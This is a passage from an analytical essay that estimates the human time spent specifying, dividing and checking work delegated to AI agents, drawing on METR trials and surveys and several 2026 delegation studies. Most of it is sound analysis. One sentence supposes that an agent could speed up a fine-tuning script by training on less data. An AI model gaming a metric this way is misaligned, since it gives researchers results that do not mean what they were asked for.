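| Expected redoing | 180 | 30 | 30 |
| Joining | 0 | 30 | 120 |
| Total | 260 | 175 | 315 |
| Saved, compared with 300 by hand | 40 | 125 | −15 |

The agent has a 0.6 chance of failing at the whole project, which adds 0.6 × 300 = 180 minutes of expected work by hand. Each piece takes 10 minutes to specify and 5 to check, and its 0.1 chance of failure adds 6 expected minutes of work by hand. The total is 21 minutes per piece, or 105 minutes for all five, not counting the time to divide the project and join the pieces.

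Dividing the project more than doubles the time spent on specification, and nearly all of the saving comes from having less to redo. Most of that saving does not require the agent to be better at small tasks. If the project fails whenever any of its five pieces is wrong, and the pieces fail independently, a 0.6 chance of failure for the project corresponds to about 0.17 for each piece. At that rate, a researcher who checks the pieces separately can expect to spend about 50 minutes redoing work instead of 180, because one bad script no longer means rewriting all five. The other 20 minutes of the saving depend on the assumption that the agent makes fewer mistakes on short tasks.

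Dividing a project saves less time if failed work is partly usable. If the researcher had to redo only half the work after each failure, the project would take 170 minutes delegated whole and 160 minutes in pieces. Someone who can easily repair a mostly correct project therefore has little reason to divide it.

Dividing the project into smaller pieces can also take more time than it saves. Delegating each of the five pieces takes 29 minutes before any redoing, including its share of the dividing and joining. If delegating a half-hour piece also took 29 minutes, ten of them would take 290 minutes even if the agent never failed. There would also be 45 pairs of pieces that might not fit together, instead of 10.

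### Pieces that depend on one another

In the ticket experiment, the loader holds out some tickets for testing, and the training and evaluation scripts must both use the same split. The researcher can specify this in one sentence by having the loader save a list of the held-out tickets. Suppose instead that the researcher is testing a new training method that picks each batch of tickets based on the model's latest mistakes. The loader needs the model's predictions, the training script has to supply them at the right moment, and the evaluation must not influence which tickets come next. The researcher has to design most of the method before describing any piece of it, and the scripts may fail when combined even if each works on its own.

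With the numbers in the last column, delegating the pieces takes 15 minutes longer than doing everything by hand. Delegating the pieces is faster than working by hand if dividing and joining them takes less than 195 minutes, but above 155 minutes, delegating the whole project is faster still. When the parts of a project are closely connected, the best choice may be to give the whole project to one agent and do one long check.

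Errors can also pass from piece to piece. *Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination* (2026) is a pilot study of agents that work out value-added tax in five required steps, including classifying the sale and finding the rate. All five must be right, so if the steps were independent, the chance of a fully correct answer would be the product of their success rates. Steps are rarely independent, since a wrong classification can distort everything that follows. More answers are fully correct than the product predicts if mistakes cluster on the same hard cases, and fewer are if handovers introduce new mistakes.

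A survey of agent failures, *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), also found that agents that carry out most steps correctly, or meet most of the constraints on a plan, frequently fail the complete task. One explanation it offers is that most agents have little ability to notice an early mistake and go back. Checking each piece before starting the next gives the researcher a chance to catch such mistakes. But if the loader lets test tickets into the training data and the five-minute check misses it, all four later scripts can pass their own checks even though the final accuracy is not a reliable measure of performance on unseen tickets.

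### Which machine learning work separates well

Data loaders, evaluation scripts and sweeps are good candidates for splitting off because each connects to the rest of the project in only a few places and can be checked separately. The researcher can count the tickets that come out of a loader and read a few. They can test an evaluation script on predictions whose accuracy they already know. The runs in a sweep share one specification and one metric, like the experiments in Karpathy's autoresearch, and no run depends on another's result.

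Finding out why a training run diverged, meaning that its loss climbed and never recovered, is much harder to divide. The researcher could give each of five agents one possible cause to investigate. Suppose a corrupt batch of data and a high learning rate were each enough to ruin the run. The agent that removes the corrupt batch sees the run diverge anyway and reports that the batch was not to blame. The agent that lowers the learning rate also sees the run diverge and rules out the learning rate. Both agents did what the researcher asked, but both conclusions are wrong. Somebody has to realize that there could be two causes and test them together, and each result changes which test is worth running next.

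Large changes to existing software divide well into pieces when the old version can be used to check the new one. *Scientific computing in the age of agentic AI*, by Li, Rubinsteyn and colleagues, collects eight accounts of scientists using coding agents, mostly in biology. The contributors generally split a broad goal into a series of changes and built tests for the intermediate stages. One group moved MHCflurry, a deep learning model used in immunology, from one neural network library, TensorFlow, to another, PyTorch. The move changed nearly 10,000 lines in about 130 files. The group could compare the new version's predictions with the old one's, and the predictions agreed within small tolerances.

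These projects also suggest how much effort it takes to join the pieces. Contributors often found that the final stage took the most effort, because some faults appeared only when the complete program ran on real data. One contributor had agents rewrite STAR, a program that matches RNA fragments to a genome, and had to trace individual fragments through both versions to get beyond 90% agreement with the original. In another project, a faulty check led the agent to change correct code. Only one of the eight projects needed almost no human input after the first prompt. It was a small set of local edits to speed up an existing program, and the output had to stay byte-for-byte identical. Li and colleagues did not time the work, so the accounts show where people spent their effort but not how much time they saved by dividing the work.

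### What it costs one model to hand pieces to another

AI models also delegate to other models, and two studies from autumn 2026 measured the computing cost of doing so, but not the human time. They are useful here because the delegating model, like a researcher, has to describe a piece of the task, read the result and fix what is wrong.

In the experiments by Jain, Claude Opus 5.5 either completed small coding jobs itself or delegated the code to a much smaller model.

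| Arrangement | Jobs that passed hidden tests | Large model's cost per success |
|---|---|---|
| First set, Opus alone | 15 of 15 | $0.136 |
| First set, one package handed over | 12 of 15 | $0.214 |
| First set, Opus free to divide the job | 14 of 15 | $0.199 |
| Second set, Opus alone | 45 of 45 | $0.153 |
| Second set, handed to Nemotron Cascade 2 | 12 of 45 | $1.313 |
| Second set, handed to Qwen3-Coder | 0 of 45 | No successes |

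On the second set, delegating to Nemotron cost about 8.6 times as much per success as working directly. These counts leave out 16 sessions that a spending limit stopped before they began, which Jain replaced. When Opus was free to divide a job, it was told to do so only if the parts were independent. It divided 5 of the 15 jobs, each into three packages, and all five passed. Nine of the ten undivided jobs also passed. These results don't show that dividing helped, because the numbers are too small and Opus chose which jobs to divide.

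Many pieces on the second set failed because they broke written rules about how to fit the existing code. One rule required the names of a function's inputs to stay exactly the same. The small models often dropped an underscore from the start of a name, which rarely matters to the rest of a program, and the system rejected 36 pieces for this alone. Jain later tested those pieces without the rule. 19 of them worked, but the other 17 were wrong, so dropping the rule would not have been enough. Stating what passes between the pieces is therefore a specification task of its own, and a mistake in it can cause working code to be rejected.

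Gu and Lin (2026), in *Delegent*, got much better results by delegating different work. In their system, a large model delegates to a small one that runs on the user's own hardware. A short instruction tells the large model to delegate finding the relevant code, reproducing the bug and running the tests, but to make the code changes itself. Each small-model helper returns a report of at most 150 words, and the large model must check any fact its solution depends on.

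GPT-6.1-Sol solved 29 of 50 long programming tasks by itself, at $2.11 each. With a 27-billion-parameter helper it again solved 29, at $0.70 each, or about $0.81 if the user also pays for the helper at market prices. Savings grew with the length of the task. On tasks where the large model alone would have made fewer than 25 calls, delegation typically cut the cost to about 60% of the original, though 11% of these tasks cost more with delegation. On tasks where it would have made over 200 calls, the cost fell to about a quarter, and no task cost more. The break-even rule predicts this pattern. But delegation was slower, taking 38 minutes on the median long task instead of 25.

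The choice of pieces mattered more than the helper's ability. A helper with only 2 billion parameters solved none of 30 long tasks by itself. GPT-6.1-Sol solved 29 of 50 tasks alone, 22 when paired with this helper without the instruction, and 30 when paired with it and given the instruction. GPT-6.1-Sol had been making 23 calls per task to maintain a task list and message its helpers. The instruction also told it not to keep a list, and it stopped making nearly all of those calls.

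A researcher could divide the work of investigating a diverged run in the same way. Agents can find the step at which the loss jumped, list the tickets in that batch, and rerun from an earlier checkpoint with a lower learning rate. The researcher then interprets the findings together and chooses the next test. The requests can be short. In the experiments by Gu and Lin, GPT-6.1-Sol wrote an average of 45 words for each helper and Claude Opus 5.5 wrote 130, which a person could type in one to four minutes. Deciding what to ask would take a person more time, which token prices do not measure.

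Short reports keep the large model's context small, but anything the helper leaves out is lost. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) describes this trade-off mathematically for copies of the same model. A single agent must keep track of more text as it works, while a divided task loses information each time one agent summarizes its work for the next. The "crossover depth" is the number of steps at which dividing the task becomes worthwhile. The paper builds on earlier work on splitting long texts, which found that splitting helps when a model's errors increase quickly with length and the parts don't depend too much on each other.

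### Plans that have to change

Employers on online labour markets such as Amazon's Mechanical Turk had to divide work among strangers long before AI agents existed. In a common arrangement, one worker divides the job, for example by outlining an article, many others complete the parts, and another combines them. Software designers have since borrowed from this experience. *Designing LLM Chains by Adapting Techniques from Crowdsourcing Workflows* (2023) drew on 107 papers to describe the choices involved in dividing work among crowd workers or calls to a language model.

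Crowd workers could shorten texts and label images because those jobs can be divided into independent tasks that anyone can do. Retelny (2017), in *Expert crowdsourcing with flash teams and organizations*, argued that goals such as web development can't be divided this way and require deep knowledge. Retelny's alternative was to hire experts, first in teams that software helped assemble and manage, and then in larger organisations that could be rearranged quickly. AI agents know far more than a typical crowd worker and can work for hours, so they can be given much larger pieces. That removes the problem of expertise, but the parts of a website still depend on one another.

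A plan made in advance works if the result of one piece cannot change what the next piece should be. The five scripts for the ticket experiment meet this condition, but the experiment itself may not. Suppose the first runs show that accuracy stops improving at 2,000 tickets because a third of the labels are wrong. The rest of the sweep is then pointless, and the project needs a new piece to correct the labels.

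If the researcher specifies all five pieces at the start and an early result makes the last three useless, they lose 30 minutes of writing. Specifying each piece only when its turn comes avoids that loss but adds four interruptions of three minutes each, or 12 minutes in total. By this calculation, writing everything at the start saves time on average only if the chance of such a result is below 40%. The researcher would accept a higher chance if the agents could work on all five pieces at once and the results were urgent.

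Tomašev and colleagues also reject fixed plans for long or uncertain tasks. The person or agent in charge may have to divide the work again if the goal changes, a dataset becomes unavailable or an intermediate result fails its check. They suggest considering several ways to divide a task and keeping the rejected ones, so that replanning doesn't have to start from scratch.

### Agents that divide their own tasks

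In the 300-minute project, dividing the task and joining the pieces took 70 of the 175 minutes. The researcher could delegate these steps too, by specifying the whole project in 20 minutes, letting an agent divide it, do the pieces and join them, and then checking the result in 60 minutes. The researcher doesn't see the pieces, so a failure again means redoing all 300 minutes of work. This approach takes less time on average than dividing the project by hand if the agent's own planning reduces the chance of failure from 0.6 to below about 0.32.

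Agents already divide their work without being told to. In Gu and Lin's tests, GPT-6.1-Sol running in Claude Code started helpers on 98% of the long tasks even without their system. *OneDayAgent* (2026) makes division a fixed stage that turns a long request into an ordered list of smaller tasks and keeps the original request as the purpose of each one. Later tasks receive a record of the overall state but not every action behind it, and a final step combines the answers. If the record leaves out, for example, that the loader skipped 300 damaged tickets, the agent that draws the plot cannot mention them.

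People find this kind of planning difficult as well. Heath and Staudenmayer (2001), in *Coordination Neglect*, argued that organisations must divide a task and then integrate the parts, and that people make mistakes at both stages. *SwarmBench* (2026), which tests language models as managers of other agents, lists similar faults to look for, including vague assignments such as "help me think", agents with overlapping jobs, and agents that start without a clear task.

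An agent that doesn't know the field may also invent work. *Multi-Modal Agents for Power Distribution Defect Detection* (2026) describes an agent that planned inspections of electrical equipment. It split a single area into several for no reason and scheduled inspections of equipment that did not exist. An agent planning the ticket experiment might create a separate evaluation for each language when all the tickets are in English. The researcher could spot this in the plan within seconds, but would need much longer to work out from the finished code why it contained six evaluations.

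*When to Use Subagents* (2026) proposes that agents first check whether a task can be divided. Its method starts a helper only where it predicts a "bridge", the mathematical term for a link that is the only connection between two parts of a network. If the prediction is wrong, agents can end up waiting for one another, and the paper warns that such failures can be harder to trace than those of a single agent.

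Tomašev and colleagues propose another rule for dividing tasks, which they call "contract-first decomposition". If the result of a piece would be too subjective, costly or complex to verify, the agent should keep dividing it until someone can check every piece. This rule suits the five scripts. For a diverged run, it produces a list of facts that agents can verify one by one, such as the step at which the loss jumped, but no way to check the explanation that connects them.

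A task can be divided sensibly and still not be worth doing. Monospace Mentor's *AI can be a great help in doing the wrong thing well* (2026) is a developer's account of an agent that offered to make an app's connection to the streaming site Twitch more resilient. The developer approved the proposal without understanding it. The first attempt took hours, and a reviewing agent found too many flaws to save it. The developer then told the agent to break the job into smaller chunks, and it produced a lot of new code with tests. The code handled every conceivable failure, far more than a simple interactive website needed, and a further review concluded that it was not worth maintaining. By then the work had taken a day. Dividing the job had made the agent better at building something the developer didn't need, although at first the result seemed to justify the division.

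The developer concluded that they have to understand what the agent plans to do before it writes any code. In the ticket experiment, the researcher has to read the agent's list of pieces and judge whether the finished plot would answer the question. The researcher also has to check what passes between the scripts and, most importantly, that the training and evaluation scripts use the same list of held-out tickets. Running 50 tickets through all five scripts before starting the sweep would show in a few minutes whether the scripts work together, but not whether the team should be collecting more tickets or correcting the labels on those it has.

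## How much time delegation saves in measured studies

Studies of how much time AI saves usually start timing after somebody has decided what the task is. In the warmup example, doing the test by hand takes 40 minutes. Delegating it also takes 40, including 12 to write the specification. A study that gave the researcher a finished specification would count only the other 28 minutes and report a saving of 12, although a researcher who has to write the specification saves nothing.

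### Typing a prompt or pasting one

The most direct measurement of prompt-writing comes from tasks that take under five minutes by hand, such as adding seven numbers or writing a review of a water bottle. In *The efficiency-gain illusion*, Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave 1,001 people four such tasks each. They randomly assigned people to work alone or with a GPT-4o chatbot, which people had to prompt at least once.

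People took an average of 93.7 seconds alone and 86.2 seconds with the chatbot, a difference that may be due to chance. With the chatbot, they spent 48.7 seconds on the prompt, or 56% of the total, and the rest on the response. On the easier half of the tasks, such as naming one Olympic medalist, they were ten seconds slower with the chatbot.

The chatbot helped most when the answer was long and the request was short or easy to copy. It saved 89 seconds on writing a five-sentence product review and 57 seconds on finding five synonyms for "enjoy". But naming the colour that six other colours make took people 41 seconds longer with the chatbot, because the answer was quicker to type than the question.

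Participants could copy the wording of the task into the chatbot, and 41% of prompts were copies. People who pasted the task took 66.2 seconds, those who wrote their own prompts took 102.0, and those who worked alone took 93.7. The chatbot seems to have saved time for people who pasted the task and slowed down people who wrote their own prompts.

Yu and colleagues let participants choose whether to paste or write, so the 36-second difference may partly reflect who chose to write and why. One participant who had to name a medalist asked whether Simone Biles was one, and so had done most of the task before prompting. Everyone also had a complete description of the task on the screen, so those who wrote their own prompts spent time on wording but didn't have to work out what they wanted, which can take a researcher much longer. If research requests were as quick to write as these prompts, the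 time spent on specification would hardly matter, since 49 seconds is only 2% of a 40-minute task.

In the same experiment, a separate group underestimated how long the tasks would take with the chatbot. They predicted 99 seconds for working alone, which was nearly right, and 43 seconds with the chatbot, which was half the true figure. The 43-second error is close to the time people spent on prompts. The predictors may have counted the time the chatbot would take to answer but not the time they would need to ask, although the data can't confirm this.

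Using the chatbot did not correct the mistake. In another experiment, people who had just done two tasks with AI chose it for 44.5% of the easy tasks that followed, compared with 27.7% for those who had worked alone. Those who chose it took about seven seconds longer. If researchers misjudge their own prompting time in the same way, their reports will overstate how much time AI saves them.

### Developers working with and without AI

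The best-known experiment on experienced programmers is a randomized trial that METR ran in early 2025. Sixteen open-source developers listed 246 tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, but the developers believed that it had made them roughly 20% faster.

The developers described each task before they learned whether they could use AI for it. The measured total therefore probably excludes the time spent on these descriptions in both conditions, though it includes any time spent writing prompts later. METR also recorded the developers' screens, which makes it possible to separate prompting from waiting and reviewing. But a recording can't fully capture specification cost, because reading code to work out what to ask for looks the same as reading it to fix a bug.

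These developers knew their code very well, which makes delegation less worthwhile, and their tools are now out of date. METR began a follow-up in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks. The last column applies each result to a task that takes two hours without AI.

| Developers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval | Time for a two-hour task |
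|---|---|---|---|
| Original group, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% | 143 minutes |
| Ten of the original group, later tools | −18% | −38% to +9% | 98 minutes |
| New developers, later tools | −4% | −15% to +9% | 115 minutes |

Both of the later intervals include zero, so the figures alone don't establish that AI saved time. METR thinks the true saving was probably larger, because some developers declined to take part rather than do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting issues that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it. Some participants also left tasks unfinished when they couldn't use AI, and one finished none of those tasks. METR had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people less willing to work without AI. METR's *Progress Report*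 (2026) concludes that newer models speed developers up, but that this kind of trial is no longer a reliable way to measure by how much.

The follow-up lacks many of the tasks on which specification cost matters least. For example, someone who can finish a 20-hour task in two hours with AI could spend another three hours on the specification and still save 15. The tasks in the study were ones the developers were willing to do by hand, and some developers said they used agents for different kinds of work outside it.

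Developers also did not always do the same work with AI as without it. Some said that the quality of their code, or the amount of documentation or tests they wrote, depended on whether they could use AI. A developer who spends ten of the minutes saved by AI on extra tests appears ten minutes slower, though they may have less to explain and check later.

### One research task for everyone

When METR described these problems in February 2026, it listed several other designs, including giving every participant the same task. It tried this design on machine learning work in the autumn. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (30 November 2026) describes a pilot in which participants had eight hours of active human time to make a fine-tuning script run faster. METR randomly assigned them to use either Claude Fable 5 or an older model, Claude Opus 4.6. Participants using Fable 5 needed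 about 4.4 hours to match what those using Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, so they were about 1.8 times as fast.

This design avoids two of the problems with the developer trials. Everyone could use AI, so participants didn't have to agree to work without it and couldn't hold back the tasks on which it would help most. But the result compares one model with another, not with work done by hand, so it can't show whether delegating saved time. The pilot was also meant mainly to test the method, and METR published it as a research note, which receives less review than its research posts.

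A speedup calculated this way can correspond to a large or small difference in the result. Suppose people using the older model cut the script's running time from 60 minutes to 30 in their first four hours, then to 29 in the next four. People using the newer model who reach 29 minutes after 4.4 hours are 1.8 times as fast, but at that point their script runs only about a minute faster. If the older model's users were still making large improvements in their last few hours, the same speedup would correspond to a much larger difference in running time.

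METR had also specified the task for the participants by choosing the script and the goal, and running time is easy to measure. In ordinary work, a researcher would first have to notice that the script was worth speeding up. They would also have to say what must stay the same, because an agent can make almost any fine-tuning script faster by training on less data. The eight hours include the time participants spent instructing the AI, but not the time spent choosing and framing the task.

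The next table adds that time back, on the assumption that it is the same with either model.

| Hours choosing and framing the task | Total with Opus 4.6 | Total with Fable 5 | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 4.4 | 1.8× |
| 1 | 9 | 5.4 | 1.7× |
| 4 | 12 | 8.4 | 1.4× |
| 8 | 16 | 12.4 | 1.3× |

An hour may be plenty to frame a task as simple to state as this one, and the correction is small. But a researcher who spends a day deciding which experiment would answer a question loses most of the benefit of the better model. Assuming that a better model doesn't shorten the framing may be too pessimistic, since it might, for example, time all the team's scripts and point out the slowest.

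### What technical workers report

Surveys can cover more kinds of work than experiments can. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, and 129 academics and PhD students. The median respondent said that AI made them three times as fast. METR also asked in three ways how AI affected the value of respondents' work, and the median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times as valuable.

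The two measures differ because people use AI for tasks they would otherwise have skipped. METR gives the example of an interactive dashboard that would take a long time to build by hand but isn't very important to the project. Suppose that in a 40-hour week a researcher uses AI to finish analyses that would have taken 40 hours by hand and dashboards that would have taken 80. They have done 120 hours of work in 40, so they were three times as fast. If the dashboards are worth only as much as 20 hours of analysis, the week was 1.5 times as valuable as one without AI.

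The value questions come closer to including specification cost. One of them asked how many months the respondent would have needed, without AI, to deliver work as valuable as last month's. That month included the time they spent writing requests, answering questions and checking results, so an accurate answer would account for that time, though it would not show how the time was divided among those tasks. Someone answering the speed question could more easily consider only how quickly the agent finished.

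The accuracy of the answers is doubtful. METR expected two of the value questions to produce about the same figure, but they did not. METR's own staff reported smaller gains than any other group, perhaps because they knew that developers in the 2025 trial had overestimated theirs. Seven respondents answered tenfold or more on at least two of the value questions. METR could look at public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain.

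The sample is not representative either. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and many of the other respondents came from the professional networks of METR's staff. The median respondent retrospectively put the gain in March 2025 at 1.3 times, but METR's trial, which was under way that month, found that AI slowed down a different group of people. The same respondents put the gain at 2 times in March 2026 and expected 2.5 times a year later. These figures are better evidence of a growing feeling that AI helps than of how many hours it saves.

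### Estimates from inside Anthropic

Another approach is to ignore individual tasks and count what an organisation produces. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had in 2021–2024. In July, METR (2026) calculated what this might mean for the output of a researcher, who does other things besides coding. One of the models it used was the Cobb–Douglas function, a standard formula in economics, which gives

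growth in research output = (growth in code) ^ (share of time spent coding before AI)

Under the Cobb–Douglas formula, if coding took half of a researcher's time, eight times as much code means 8^0.5, or about 2.8, times as much research. In all the models METR considered, the increase from coding agents alone was more than twofold. The result depends on the share of time spent coding. If it had been a third, the formula would give exactly twice as much research. The result also assumes that each line of code is as good and as concise as before. If agents now write twice as many lines to do the same job, the amount of useful code has grown only fourfold, and research output doubles.

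A count of output reflects specification cost even if nobody timed it, because researchers produce less when they spend more time writing instructions. But the count can't show whether they spend 5% or 50% of the day on specification, so it can't show how much they would gain if specification became easier.

METR later had access to internal data at Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examines how far AI is accelerating the company's own AI research and development. METR published its highest-level conclusions about risk, but outsiders cannot examine much of the basis for them because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Researchers at both organisations were also unsure how to interpret much of that evidence.

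Even a precise figure for how much a company's research has sped up would not show what share of its researchers' time goes to specification. That share can grow as models get better at well-specified tasks. Suppose a project takes 10 hours of specification and 30 hours of other work, and each new generation of models halves only the other work. The project shrinks from 40 hours to 25 and then to 17.5, while specification grows from 25% of the total to 40% and then to 57%. Each generation still saves the researcher time, but less than the one before.

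In a pre-release evaluation, METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2 to be a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks. It based this judgment mainly on information from Anthropic and a version of the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Both the speedrun and METR's fixed-task pilot used a measure chosen in advance, so neither result is strong evidence about projects whose researchers still disagree about what to measure.

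### An employer's own work

Studies can move beyond ready-made tasks by using work that an organisation needs done. An earlier Epoch AI essay on how close AI was to taking its author's job proposed choosing tasks that people do regularly at work, judging how well AI does them, and repeating the test as models improve. The author tried this by giving agents parts of that job.

Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, took this approach further by testing six models on real work from Epoch AI. None met the standard that Epoch AI expects of an employee, not even the two that ranked highest on its index of general capabilities.

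The models could still have saved time despite that result, because a substandard draft may be quick to repair. Estimating the saving would require knowing how long people took to describe each task, find the faults and repair them.

An employee also has context that a model lacks, so a one-line request may be enough for the employee but not for the model. If a manager writes the context down first, the model is more likely to succeed, but the writing adds to the time it takes to use the model.

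A test on real work can separate these effects by giving each model the same task twice, once with the request a colleague would get and once with a full brief. Suppose a model meets the standard on 20% of tasks with the short request and 50% with the brief, and each task would take an employee four hours. If an employee has to redo failed work from scratch, the brief saves an average of 72 minutes per task, so it is worth writing if that takes less than 72 minutes. If the model fails equally often with both, missing context was not the main problem, and the manager can keep the request short or do the work themselves.

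### Specification time by type of task

None of these studies has separately measured the share of a researcher's time spent on specification, or how that share varies with the type of task. They handle the two main parts of that time differently.

| Study | Deciding what the task is | Instructing the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues, short tasks | The experimenters had done it | Timed separately |
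| METR's developer trials | Developers did it before the random draw | Included in the total |
| METR's fixed-task pilot | METR had done it | Included in the total |
| METR's survey, value questions | Included if people answered accurately | Included if people answered accurately |
| METR's estimate from merged code | Included in the total | Included in the total |

Only Yu and colleagues report a separate figure for prompting, and their participants had nothing to decide. METR's survey may contain some of the missing information. It asked people how they divided their working time among activities and how much they used AI for each, but METR has not yet analysed those answers. The answers are also estimates from memory, and people may not count twenty minutes spent wondering which metric to use as a separate activity.

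A better study would start timing earlier, before anyone has decided which runs to do. Researchers could bring a question from their own project, such as whether warmup matters. Half of them, chosen at random, would do the work by hand, and the other half would delegate it. Both groups would record when they were making decisions about the experiment. The group working by hand is essential because it would show how much time researchers spend on these decisions even without an agent.

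The experiment would have to cover several kinds of work, since an average could hide large differences between them. Suppose a parameter sweep and the first test of a new training method each take a researcher 60 minutes of active time to delegate. Specification takes 10 of those minutes for the sweep and 40 for the new method. A better agent that halved the time for everything except specification would cut the sweep to 35 minutes and the new method to 50. Someone who had only the two original totals would have had no reason to expect a difference.
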